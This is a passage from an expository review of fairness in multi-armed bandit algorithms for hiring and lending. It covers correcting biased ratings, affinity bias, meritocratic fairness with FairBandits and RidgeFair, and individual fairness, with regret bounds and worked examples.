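Correcting the bias also requires the firm to use each person's sex. Once it knows $\gamma$, it can score everyone by $x\cdot\gamma$, so two people with the same features get the same score. While it is still learning $\gamma$, however, it deliberately chooses some people because of their group. Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes forbids using sensitive attributes, and take no position on whether it should. In the United States, choosing people because of their group could lead to a claim of disparate treatment, even if the purpose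 was to remove prejudice.

### Why the worst case is more expensive

With accurate scores, an algorithm needs about $1/\delta^2$ trials to tell apart two arms whose values differ by $\delta$, and each trial loses at most $\delta$. With biased scores, the same number of trials may have to come from an arm like C, which loses a fixed amount each time, however close the leading arms are. An algorithm that skips these trials risks losing $\delta$ in every round. The algorithm does worst when $\delta$ makes the total loss from running the trials equal to the total loss from skipping them. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

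| | Accurate scores | Biased scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding the better arm | $1/\delta$ | $1/\delta^2$ |
| Cost of never finding it | $T\delta$ | $T\delta$ |
| Hardest gap | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ |
| Worst-case regret | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Hardest gap at $T = 10{,}000$ | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| Worst-case regret at $T = 10{,}000$ | 100 | 464 |

At a million rounds the two regrets, both of them learning costs, would be 1,000 and 10,000.

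Over long runs, the regret of Fair Phased Elimination is at most of the order of $\kappa_*^{1/3}T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, where $\kappa_*$ is the number of trials needed to estimate the bias with a variance of 1. It equals 1 when the features do little to separate the groups, as in the three-pool example, and rises when they nearly determine which group an arm belongs to. An eightfold rise in $\kappa_*$ doubles this bound. Gaucher and colleagues also prove that for some sets of arms, every algorithm has a regret of at least $\kappa_*^{1/3}T^{2/3}/8e$ on some problem. With $\kappa_* = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, this minimum is only about 21, but it means that no algorithm can avoid growth of order $T^{2/3}$ in general.

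The extra cost can disappear when the gaps between arms are fixed. Regret is then at most of the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{d}{\Delta_{\min}},\ \frac{\kappa(\Delta)}{\Delta_{\neq}^2}\right)\log T$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best two arms, and $\Delta_{\neq}$ is the gap between the best arms of the two groups. The quantity $\kappa(\Delta)$ is the smallest loss that buys an estimate of the bias with a variance of 1. The term $d/\Delta_{\min}$ would be there even with accurate scores. In the three-pool example it is 20 and the bias term is about 28, so correcting the bias dominates. If a year of sales experience were worth only 0.4, the terms would be 6.7 and 4.8, and the problem would be no harder, in order of magnitude, than one with accurate scores. In general this happens when one group contains all the nearly best arms, because a rough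 estimate of the bias is then enough to identify that group.

The extra regret also disappears when there is only one feature. Only the arms with the highest and lowest values of that feature can then be best, and choosing between them gives the algorithm enough information about the bias. The regret bound does not depend on the size of the bias: correcting a bias of 0.5 adds no more regret than correcting one of 0.1, because the algorithm must estimate both with the same precision.

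### Bias that depends on the applicant's features

Supervisors may undervalue a woman's technical training more than her sales experience, which a single $\omega$ cannot represent. *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2022) replaces $\omega$ with a societal bias term $\psi\cdot x$, with a separate coefficient for each feature. An organisation could also use these coefficients to find where the prejudice enters and address its source. To allow this flexibility, the method assumes that both groups have the same average true reward.

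Schumann and colleagues' algorithm, GroupFairTopInterval, chooses an arm at random in round $t$ with probability $1/t^{1/3}$, so about 700 of the first 10,000 choices are random. In the other rounds, it fits one regression for each arm and one for each group. It corrects the estimate for each arm in the disadvantaged group by subtracting that group's predicted reward and adding the other group's, then chooses the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. They prove that its true regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

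With more than two groups, the designer must set a common average $\rho$, and the algorithm shifts every group's scores towards it. If $\rho$ is 0.6, scores in a group that averages 0.4 rise by 0.2, and scores in a group that averages 0.7 fall by 0.1. Schumann and colleagues call the common average a strong assumption.

In simulations where five of the ten arms belonged to the disadvantaged group, the algorithm chose those arms about half the time once it had finished exploring. Its regret, measured in true reward, was about as low as an ordinary algorithm's regret measured in biased reward. As the bias increased, the ordinary algorithm chose the disadvantaged arms less often, and its regret in true reward rose.

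The tests on real data are much less informative because nobody knows the true rewards. One used household incomes in the Philippines, with arms defined by the age and sex of the head of the household. Households headed by women often had higher incomes. The algorithm treated this difference as bias and moved the share of male-headed arms it chose close to half. But Schumann and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to women working abroad, which would make it a real difference in income. The test shows that the algorithm can balance its choices between groups, but not that there was an error to correct.

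### Bias that changes with who is already there

People may also favour others like themselves, a tendency known as affinity bias. If new employees later join the hiring committee, each hire changes the bias in the next decision. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model this with one arm for each group of people who share certain traits. The average score for group $i$ is

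$$\mu_i \cdot f(\text{group } i\text{'s share of everyone selected so far})$$

where $\mu_i$ is the group's fixed true value and $f$ never falls as the share rises. The shares also include the committee's original members.

Suppose two groups have true values of 0.7 and 0.6, and each group's score is its true value multiplied by its share of the committee. With equal shares, the groups score 0.35 and 0.30, which is the correct order. Once the weaker group makes up more than about 54 per cent of the committee, it scores higher, so the committee hires more people from that group and its advantage grows. Faw and colleagues prove that this feedback can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their simulations, UCB sometimes chose the worse group more than half the time even when the original committee favoured the better one.

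The remedy is to select from the remaining groups in turn. Their shares then stay nearly equal, so $f$ reduces all their scores by almost the same proportion and the scores rank the groups correctly. The algorithm drops a group only when its average score in a phase is clearly below the best. It needs to know the total number of rounds, which must be large, but not $f$ or the committee's original make-up.

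Regret then grows only as $\log T$, but it depends heavily on the number of groups. When $f$ equals the share, ten groups with equal shares each score a tenth of their true value, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 and takes about a hundred times as many trials to detect. Knowing $f$ exactly would not avoid this, because dividing each score by $f$ would also magnify the noise. According to the lower bound in Faw and colleagues, any reliable algorithm with $K$ groups needs roughly $K^2/(\log K)^2$ times the usual number of trials for many of the poor arms.

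This method suits groups defined by skills better than groups defined by race or sex. It searches for the best group and eventually stops hiring from the others. Faw and colleagues regard the assumption that groups differ in value as problematic for sensitive attributes. They also assume that everyone hired stays on the committee, although real committees have a limited size. The method corrects only the part of the bias that depends on each group's share of the committee. If the committee also marked one group down by a fifth regardless of its share, taking turns would not correct that error.

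### Why the records cannot confirm the correction

The ratings in the three-pool example, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, could also come from a firm with no prejudice. Suppose they are the true values, and half a year of sales experience is worth less than half as much as a full year because people take months to become useful. Fair Phased Elimination would still estimate that $\omega = 0.1$ and choose A, so the firm would lose 0.1 on every hire from then on, the same loss that the correction was supposed to prevent.

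More pools can rule out some explanations. For example, men with half a year of sales experience would have an average rating of 0.4 if the supervisors were prejudiced, but 0.2 if short experience were worth less. However, no number of pools can distinguish a constant prejudice from a constant real difference that the recorded features miss, because either one would shift every score in a group by the same amount. The algorithm treats that shift as bias because the model defines it as bias.

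The assumption of equal averages has the same weakness. Suppose two pools of women have average ratings of 0.5 and 0.3, and two pools of men both average 0.6. With equal numbers from each pool, the women average 0.4 and the men 0.6, so the correction adds 0.2 to the women's ratings and the first pool of women ranks highest, at 0.7. Choosing that pool over the men gains the firm 0.1 per hire if women and men are equal on average, but loses it the same amount if the original ratings were accurate.

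Researchers can measure how much a search engine's users favour whatever appears first by showing them the same item in different positions. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) points out that nobody can change an item's group in the same way, which is why it and earlier studies assume that different groups have the same distribution of true scores. Experimenters can, however, change the group that an evaluator *perceives*. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment did this by sending employers fictitious résumés with names that sounded white or Black. This method works for a first reading of a résumé, but not when a supervisor evaluates someone they have worked with for a year.

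Having several evaluators helps only partly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) estimates a separate bias for each evaluator from their comparisons of pairs of items. If two supervisors rate the same people and one rates the women 0.2 lower than the other does, at least one of them is biased, but it is impossible to tell which from the ratings, and a prejudice they share would cause no disagreement. The method therefore assumes that groups do not differ systematically in true score and that each evaluator's bias towards a group is constant. The paper notes that both assumptions may fail, for instance because an evaluator's bias may depend on how good the item is.

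Data can sometimes count against the assumption that biased labels explain a difference in outcomes between groups, but they cannot establish it. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which datasets could have arisen by adding biased labels to a world where groups have equal outcomes. It finds this explanation improbable for one example dataset and possible for another. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) explains that professional testing standards likewise do not accept a difference in outcomes between groups as proof that a test is biased.

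A decision-maker can at least calculate how much depends on the assumption. In the example, the corrected gap between A and B is $2\omega - 0.1$, so A is the better choice only if $\omega$ exceeds 0.05. The firm doesn't need to know the exact bias, but it needs some reason to believe that the bias is above this threshold. Two papers develop this kind of sensitivity analysis for data collected in advance. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) applies its methods to the résumé experiment. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) studies predictions of diabetes, where ordinary methods understate the true risk, especially for people without health insurance. Under its method, the analyst must specify how the errors in the records arise, and then test how the predictions change under other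 assumptions.

Better still is a second, more accurate measure of the outcome, even for only some people. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study companies that compare customer-service systems using cheap scores from an AI model, whose bias may differ between systems. They prove that for any method based on the scores alone, there are two situations that produce identical scores but have different best options, so the method must be wrong at least half of the time in one of them. Their solution is to have human experts check some of the cases:

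$$\text{estimated value} = \text{average score} + \text{average of } \frac{\text{checked value} - \text{score}}{\text{probability of a check}}$$

In the second average, unchecked cases count as zero. Dividing by the probability is the same weighting that Li and colleagues applied to interviews. It matters here because companies tend to check cases that look suspicious, and without it the estimate could stay wrong no matter how many checks were made. In a test on classifying support tickets, the method found the best system in all 40 trials and reduced the cost of checking by 90 per cent.

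An employer could apply this by having outside assessors judge samples of employees' work without knowing who produced them. It would then have to assume that the assessors are unbiased, but hiding the workers' sex makes that easier to defend than the assumption that women and men are equally productive in a particular job.

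## Never favouring a worse option over a better one

An employer with a trustworthy measure of performance still has to decide how much evidence it needs before preferring one applicant to another. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed a strict answer: an algorithm may give one applicant a better chance than another only if that applicant really is better. They call an algorithm $\delta$-fair if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds in every round $t$ for every pair of arms $i$ and $j$:

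$$\pi_t(i) > \pi_t(j) \quad \text{only if} \quad \mu(i) > \mu(j)$$

Here $\pi_t(i)$ is the chance that the algorithm chooses arm $i$ in round $t$, given the record so far, and $\mu(i)$ is the arm's true expected reward. When the arms are people with features, each person's expected reward given those features replaces $\mu(i)$. Researchers call this rule meritocratic fairness, although *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* uses the same name for a rule that makes each arm's chance of being chosen proportional to its merit.

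Two arms with equal expected rewards must have equal chances of being chosen, because neither may be favoured over the other. But a better arm need not have a higher chance than a worse one. Choosing all arms with equal probability never breaks the rule, so the guarantee is useful only with a bound on regret. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) describe a related loophole they call "conditional discrimination". A firm could hire the man whenever he is the better candidate and toss a coin whenever the woman is. The firm loses reward each time the coin picks the weaker man, so an algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero cannot keep doing this when the woman is clearly better.

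### Why the rule slows learning

The best unrestricted policy already satisfies the rule if it breaks ties at random, so fairness causes no permanent loss of reward. Joseph and colleagues' main finding is that the rule nevertheless makes this policy take longer to learn.

Ordinary algorithms act on leads that may be due to luck. In the three-arm example, the second and third arms both succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the second succeeds on its first trial and the third fails, UCB gives the second a higher score and Thompson sampling gives it a better chance of being chosen. Both algorithms then break the rule. A fair algorithm must give the two arms an equal chance of being chosen until it can rule out luck with high confidence.

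Jabbari and colleagues argue against excusing a few unfair decisions as necessary for learning, because learning can last a long time, or never end, and the people judged in the meantime may be badly treated. They also see no clear way to permit a small fraction of unfair decisions without permitting discrimination against an equally small group.

The number of people affected can be large. In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) simulated a UCB algorithm that saw ten applicants in each of 10,000 rounds and accepted everyone whose upper confidence bound was positive. Over all the rounds, it rejected an average of nearly 400 applicants while accepting someone worse in the same round. They were only 0.4 per cent of all applicants, but each would have a legitimate complaint.

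### FairBandits

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm for arms without features, FairBandits, repeats four steps.

1. **Calculate an interval for each arm.** The interval is the arm's average reward plus or minus

$$r_t(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log\left(\pi^2t^2/3\delta\right)}{2n_t(a)}}$$

   where $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the arm and $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy.

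2. **Link arms whose intervals overlap.** Arms joined by a series of links form a chain, even if the intervals at its two ends do not overlap.
3. **Keep the top chain.** This is the chain containing the arm with the highest upper limit. The algorithm permanently drops every arm outside it.
4. **Hold an equal lottery** among the arms in the top chain.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its arm's true mean in every round. When this holds, each dropped arm is worse than every arm in the chain. The algorithm chooses among the arms in the chain with equal probability, so it never favours a worse arm over a better one.

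The chains can force the algorithm to give two arms equal chances even when it has established that one is better. Suppose three arms have intervals of 0.74–0.86, 0.64–0.76 and 0.54–0.66. The top arm is certainly better than the bottom one. But the top arm might equal the middle arm, and the middle arm might equal the bottom arm, so the arms in each of those pairs need equal chances. All three arms therefore stay in the lottery.

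In the running example, with means of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the best arm's interval separates from the others once the radius falls below 0.1. Take simple Hoeffding intervals, with an error probability of 0.001 for each arm:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.001)}{2n}} = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 380$$

If the averages are close to the true means, the lottery lasts until the algorithm has chosen each arm about 380 times. The 760 choices of the two worse arms lose 0.2 each, or about 150 in total. A UCB algorithm with the same kind of interval would choose each worse arm at most about 95 times and lose at most about 38 in total. It can stop choosing a worse arm when that arm's upper limit drops below the best arm's, whereas the fair algorithm has to wait until their intervals no longer overlap.

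These intervals are valid for a single check after a fixed number of trials. FairBandits checks in every round, so it needs wider intervals. With a total error probability of 0.003, it would need about 1,170 choices of each arm and would lose about 470. In either case, the loss stops growing once the intervals separate. The second and third arms are then no longer chosen, which the rule allows because both are worse than the first.

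### Why the cost grows with the cube of the number of arms

With three arms the delay is modest, but it grows quickly as arms are added. In round $t$, each of $K$ arms in the lottery has had about $t/K$ trials, so its interval is about $\sqrt{K/t}$ wide, leaving out constants and logarithms. A chain can stretch across $K$ such intervals. The worst arm in it may therefore be worse than the best by about

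$$K\sqrt{\frac{K}{t}} = \sqrt{\frac{K^3}{t}}$$

Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives the bound that Joseph and colleagues prove for $\delta < 1/\sqrt{T}$:

$$R(T) = O\left(\sqrt{K^3T\log\frac{TK}{\delta}}\right)$$

The average loss per round becomes small only when $T$ is well above $K^3$. For an algorithm such as UCB, $T$ needs to be well above only $K$. With 100 arms, these thresholds are a million rounds and a hundred rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rule does not make regret grow faster with $T$, since ordinary algorithms also have worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

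A cleverer algorithm could not avoid the cube. To prove this, Joseph and colleagues construct a ladder of arms, where arm $i$ has one of two equally likely means:

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{i}{3K} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{3} + \frac{i+1}{3K}$$

Each arm has two possible values, and the higher value for one arm is the lower value for the next, so any two neighbours are equal with probability one quarter. As long as two neighbours could plausibly be equal given the evidence, a fair algorithm has to give them the same chance of being chosen. If this is true of every pair of neighbours, all $K$ arms must have the same chance. Choosing uniformly at random earns about 1/2 per round, while the best arm earns at least 2/3.

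Telling apart two values that differ by $1/(3K)$ takes on the order of $K^2$ trials of an arm. Each arm gets only one round in $K$, so the lottery lasts for on the order of $K^3$ rounds. With ten arms, the difference is 1/30, so the lottery takes roughly 900 trials per arm, or 9,000 rounds. An unfair algorithm could concentrate on the best arms long before it had ranked the worst ones.

The definition of fairness concerns fixed means, but the proof can treat them as random because an algorithm that is fair for every set of means is also fair when the means are drawn at random. After any record of results, there is then a probability that two neighbouring arms have equal means. If the algorithm favours one of them while that probability is too high, it will break the fairness rule more often than $\delta$ allows.

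Joseph and colleagues also consider a weaker rule, which requires equal chances for equal arms but allows favouring a worse arm over a better one. All their results, including this lower bound, still hold under that rule. The delay therefore comes from having to give equal arms equal chances before knowing which arms are equal.

### Applicants with features

Joseph and colleagues extend the rule to a model in which each arm is a group of people. One applicant from each group arrives in every round, and each group has its own unknown function from features to expected reward. They give the example of test scores, which may be less informative about applicants from wealthy families who can pay for tutors. The algorithm has to compare the individual applicants in each round, so an applicant from a group with weaker members on average must have at least an equal chance of being chosen in any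 round where she is the better candidate.

How quickly a fair algorithm can learn here depends on whether a learner can tell its good predictions from guesses. The KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, which *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) applies to linear models, describes learners that may decline to predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction a KWIK learner makes is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Each time it declines, it receives a noisy observation of the right answer. A KWIK learner is judged by $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$, the largest number of times it can decline.

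Joseph and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for fair bandit learning can be converted into an efficient algorithm for KWIK learning, and vice versa.

The fair algorithm runs one KWIK learner for each group. If any learner makes no prediction, the algorithm chooses among all the applicants with equal probability. Otherwise, it puts an interval of $\pm\varepsilon$ around each prediction and chains the intervals as before. A learner that makes no prediction gets its observation only if its group's applicant is chosen, which has probability $1/K$. Across $K$ learners, there may therefore be on the order of $K^2m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ rounds in which all the applicants enter the lottery. In the other rounds, the chosen applicant is worse than the best by at most $2K\varepsilon$.

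The opposite conversion uses the fair algorithm's choices to measure an unknown quantity. Suppose an applicant's true expected reward is 0.47. The conversion pairs the applicant with a second arm whose reward is known, and calculates the algorithm's probability of choosing each when the known reward is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the algorithm favours the applicant at 0.4 and the second arm at 0.5, the applicant's expected reward must lie between those values, because a fair algorithm favours an arm only when that arm is better. If it gives both arms equal chances at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the converted learner makes no prediction, and the algorithm has to play one of these comparisons. Choosing each arm with equal probability loses reward in most of them, so an algorithm with low regret cannot do this too often.

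For linear rewards, known KWIK learners can be used to build a fair algorithm with regret at most of order $T^{4/5}K^{6/5}d^{3/5}$, or $K^3$ if that is larger, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. This bound grows faster than the regret of LinUCB but is still polynomial in the number of groups and features.

Fairness adds far more regret with other kinds of reward. Suppose each applicant has $d$ yes-or-no attributes and repays a loan only if she has every attribute on her group's unknown list (a conjunction), such as a degree and no previous default. An ordinary algorithm can start by assuming that all $d$ attributes are on a group's list, and cross off any that a successful borrower lacks. With $K$ groups, its regret is of order $K^2d$. Every fair algorithm has a worst-case regret of order $2^d$. For two groups and 20 attributes, $K^2d$ is 80 and $2^d$ is about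 a million.

To see why, suppose applicants arrive in order of how many attributes they have, fewest first, and all of them so far have defaulted. The next applicant will repay if the list contains exactly her attributes, but will default if it contains all $d$ attributes. The earlier defaults are consistent with both possibilities, because each earlier applicant lacked an attribute that she has. The same uncertainty arises for every combination of attributes except the full set. The ordinary algorithm treats such applicants as bad risks and favours anyone already known to be good, which is unfair whenever the applicant it passes over would also have repaid.

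### Comparing individuals instead of groups

The 2016 model requires known groups, with exactly one applicant from each in every round. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) lists this among the model's unrealistic assumptions. *Meritocratic Fairness for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement. Up to $K$ people may arrive, one set of linear coefficients applies to everyone, and the rule covers every pair of individuals, whatever their groups. The algorithm, RidgeFair, can select one person, a fixed number, or any number.

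RidgeFair estimates the coefficients by ridge regression, a version of least squares that holds the estimates closer to zero. It then gives a person with features $x$ an interval extending this far on either side of the predicted reward:

$$w_t(x) = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}\left(\sqrt{2d\log\frac{1+t/\gamma}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\gamma}\right)$$

The matrix $V_t$ summarises the features of the people selected so far, and $\gamma \geq 1$ sets the strength of the pull towards zero. People with unusual features have wider intervals.

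Suppose five applicants compete for three interviews.

| Applicant | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85–0.95 | Interview |
| B | 0.80–0.90 | Interview |
| C | 0.60–0.75 | Half a chance |
| D | 0.50–0.70 | Half a chance |
| E | 0.20–0.30 | No interview |

A and B form the top chain, and there is room for both. C and D form the next chain and enter a lottery for the last place. If the employer could interview as many people as it wanted, RidgeFair would need no lottery and would accept everyone in any chain that contains a person whose upper limit is above zero.

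When RidgeFair selects one person per round, its regret is at most of order $dK\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $K$ again comes from the chains. UCB loses at most about the width of the chosen person's interval, and observing that person narrows the interval. RidgeFair can lose the combined width of every interval in the chain, but it observes only the person it picks.

The new bound is still a large improvement on the 2016 one. With five groups that each have their own coefficients for ten features, the 2016 bound becomes useful only after about 16 million rounds and the new one after about 62,500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

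The 2018 paper also considers infinite sets of options, where many options can be almost identical. If the set has corners and the rewards are linear, the best option is at a corner. The FairGap algorithm picks the corner with the highest estimated reward if its confidence interval doesn't overlap the runner-up's, and otherwise draws at random from the whole set. Its regret is of order $\log T/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the best two corners. Some dependence on $\Delta$ is unavoidable, because any fair algorithm has regret of at least order $1/\Delta$ on some problems.

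Fair learning is impossible when the options form a circle, which has no corners. Each point has neighbours too close to distinguish from it, and these links form a chain all the way round. A fair algorithm therefore has to keep choosing at random, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

### When a choice affects later rewards

A firm's hiring decisions can change who applies later. Jabbari and colleagues therefore adapt the rule by replacing an option's immediate reward with its long-term value. This is the total reward that follows if the firm makes the best choices afterwards, with rewards counting for less the further away they are. A rule based on immediate reward alone would forbid a firm from recruiting in an unfamiliar place where it expects to find better candidates later.

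Never favouring a worse option can make the learning period much longer. Suppose a firm faces a sequence of 20 stages, and at each one it can continue to the next stage or turn back to the start. Every stage gives a reward of 0.5, except that the last may give 1. Until the firm has seen the last stage, continuing and turning back may be equally good, so a fair algorithm has to toss a coin between them. Reaching the last stage takes 19 heads in a row, which requires about a million tosses on average. An unrestricted algorithm could get there in 19 steps.

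Allowing slightly unequal chances does not solve the problem, but it helps to forbid favouring an option only when it is worse by more than some margin $\alpha$. Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm satisfies this weaker rule. The number of rounds it needs to learn is polynomial in the number of stages, but still grows exponentially with how far ahead the firm looks. A firm using it could favour one population of applicants over a slightly better one, but not over a substantially better one.

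### Fairness for every context at once

The bounds so far hold for any sequence of applicants, including the worst case. Zhang and Wang obtain much lower regret in a setting with a fixed set of arms, such as the creators on a video platform, where each round brings one viewer drawn at random from a fixed population. Their rule is also stricter in one respect, because with probability at least $1-\delta$ it must hold in every round for every viewer who *could* arrive, not just the one who does. This gives a creator whose work appeals to a rare kind of viewer the same protection as one with a mass audience.

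The rule raises the lowest guaranteed regret for linear rewards from the order of $\log T$ to the order of $\log^2T$ (taking $\delta$ to be of order $1/T$). Without the rule, an algorithm makes mistakes in round $t$ only for viewers whose best two arms are within about $1/\sqrt{t}$ of each other. By the earlier calculation about near-ties, it therefore loses about $1/t$ per round, or $\log T$ in total.

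A fair algorithm needs intervals that are almost certain to hold throughout, and these are wider by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$. It has to hold a lottery for every viewer within this wider zone. More viewers are in the zone and the lottery can lose more on each, so the total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\log T}{t} \approx \log^2T$$

Over a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\log^2T$ about 190.

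Zhang and Wang prove that the extra factor is unavoidable with a two-armed example. One arm's reward is $x$, a feature of the viewer that is uniform between −1 and 1, and the other's is an unknown constant $\theta$. No fair algorithm can yet prefer either arm for viewers whose $x$ is close to $\theta$. In a simulation with ten arms, ten features and 5,000 rounds, their fair algorithm had regret on the same scale as that of ordinary algorithms and made far fewer unfair decisions.

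This is consistent with the $K^3$ and $\sqrt{T}$ results, because Zhang and Wang's assumptions exclude the cases that produce them. They require near-ties to be rare, whereas a sequence of applicants can include a near-tie in every round. They also require each arm to be clearly the best for some fixed share of viewers, so every arm keeps generating useful data. The ladder of arms has no viewers to vary, and most of its arms are never best. Their result also describes how regret grows with $T$ for a fixed number of arms, so the constants hide the effect of $K$. A platform with a few creators and a varied audience can expect the lower regret, but an employer choosing among a hundred similar candidates cannot.

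### Manipulated rewards

A fair algorithm relies on rewards as evidence of merit, which gives sellers and creators a reason to distort ratings or clicks. Zhang and Wang show that a small total amount of manipulation can make their basic algorithms persistently unfair, so that in a fixed share of rounds an arm is clearly less likely to be chosen than an equal or worse one. Regret also becomes much worse in some cases, but in others its order of growth stays the same because the unfairness is between equally good arms, and favouring one of them loses no reward. A platform that monitors only revenue could therefore miss the unfairness.

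The platform can defend against manipulation by demanding more evidence before it treats arms unequally. If it knows in advance a limit $C$ on the total manipulation, it can explore for longer and widen its confidence intervals to allow for it. This restores fairness, and regret for linear rewards is of order $\log^2T + C$, which is the best possible. Zhang and Wang leave open what to do when $C$ is unknown.

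### What the rule requires of features

Two applicants in the same round who differ only in an irrelevant feature have the same expected reward, so the rule gives them equal chances. RidgeFair achieves this from the first round without identifying the irrelevant features. As long as its intervals are valid, both applicants' intervals contain the same true value, so the intervals overlap and the applicants are in the same chain. OBSI, by contrast, only reduces the influence of irrelevant features.

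An ordinary algorithm can break this part of the rule by exploring. In a second simulation by Joseph and colleagues, published in the technical version of the 2018 paper, applicants had two features, and only the first affected reward. The two features always had the same value in the majority group but were independent in the minority. During the first 25 rounds, UCB was more likely to mistreat members of the majority, because its uncertainty bonus favoured the less familiar combinations of features found in the minority, which allowed the irrelevant feature to influence its choices.

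The protection does not extend to people in different rounds. For example, a lender might decide on one applicant at a time, with "approve" and "reject" as the two arms. If approval has the higher expected reward, the rule requires only that it be at least as likely as rejection. The lender could therefore approve everyone with a clean record who applies on a Monday and toss a coin for identical applicants on a Tuesday. The fairness rule allows this, though a lender trying to keep regret low would have reason to avoid it, since tossing a coin loses money.

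Changing an irrelevant feature for one person, but not their rivals, can also affect a single competition. Suppose a rival's interval is 0.70–0.80 and an applicant's is 0.50–0.65, so the applicant has no chance of being chosen. If the same applicant had registered on a day when few people do, their interval might be 0.40–0.75, which overlaps with the rival's and would give the applicant a 50% chance. The flip probability is therefore not zero, even though the algorithm has not favoured a worse candidate.

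This rule allows an algorithm to discriminate by a protected attribute if that attribute predicts reward. In the earlier lending example, approving a married applicant with a clean record earns 0.15 on average, and approving an unmarried one loses 0.05. If a lender has money for only one loan, the rule lets it always choose the married applicant, and an algorithm with low regret eventually will, even though the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids this.

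Withholding the attribute can break the rule. Suppose being unmarried lowered the expected reward by 0.4 instead of 0.2. An unmarried applicant with a clean record would then have an expected reward of −0.25, and a married applicant without one −0.15. A policy that uses only the records would rank the unmarried applicant higher, despite the lower expected reward. The designer can avoid this contradiction by defining merit as the expected reward given only the allowed features, but then the proxy effect also counts as merit. The designer therefore has to decide which features are allowed before applying meritocratic fairness, which cannot replace that decision.

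### Whether reward measures merit

The rule protects whoever scores highest on the employer's chosen measure, which may not reflect merit. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that predicts performance reviews from résumés and tests its model for fairness against those same reviews. If the reviews are biased, the test is too, so a biased model can pass it. A guarantee that the algorithm never favours a lower-rated applicant has the same weakness when supervisors unfairly mark some people down.

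Joseph and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that the definition does not guarantee a correction for past inequities or biased data. It assumes that an accurate mapping from features to quality exists, and guarantees fairness while an algorithm learns and uses that mapping. They regard the rule as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

That reply is convincing when the measure is accurate, but when the measure is biased, the rule isn't even necessary for fairness. In the earlier hiring example, prejudiced ratings placed the pool of women below the pool of men, although the women were better. The rule, applied to those ratings, forbids giving the women the better chance, and more data only makes the algorithm more confident in choosing the men.

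An employer could instead apply the rule to corrected ratings, provided that the intervals also include uncertainty about the correction. If it knows only that supervisors mark women down by between 0 and 0.2, a woman's interval will never be narrower than 0.2, however many ratings it collects. She would always share a lottery with any man whose score fell within that interval. This is a reasonable way to treat people who can't be ranked on the evidence, but part of the loss that the rule causes during learning would become permanent.

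A deeper objection applies even if measurement is perfect. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) argues that if the point of rewarding merit is to reward hard work, unequal childhoods defeat that purpose, because any data will mix effort and talent with opportunity. Ranking people within their own groups is one attempt to separate them. But choosing on merit also gives patients better surgeons and passengers better pilots, and that benefit does not depend on how the surgeons and pilots became good. The objection is therefore strongest for places at a university or on a training scheme, which are partly meant to create ability, and weakest where other people depend on the work.

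*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) points out that choosing the best candidate looks fair in a single round, but being chosen gives lasting advantages, which can then justify choosing the same person again. Someone who narrowly wins a first job gains experience and may be clearly ahead of the other candidates by the next application. Jabbari and colleagues' version of the rule accounts for later effects, but only when they change the employer's own reward.

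## Giving similar people similar chances

Meritocratic fairness lets an employer choose a candidate with an expected reward of 0.501 over one with 0.499 every time, once it has enough data to tell them apart. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule, known as individual fairness, that forbids this. People who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances, and the permitted difference in their chances grows with the distance between them.

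With two arms, let $p(x)$ be the probability of choosing the first arm, say "approve", for someone with features $x$. The rule is

$$|p(x) - p(x')| \leq L \cdot D(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two people and $L$ is a constant that limits how quickly chances may change with that distance. If $L = 2$ and two applicants' credit scores differ by 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.2. When $L$ is zero, everyone gets the same chance. With more than two arms, the rule limits the overall difference between two people's probabilities across all the arms.

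The rule does not determine whom to favour. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two advertisers agree about which people have similar credit, but one wants to reach people with good credit and the other wants to reach people with poor credit. Each can find the most rewarding policy that obeys the rule by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

### Who decides who is similar

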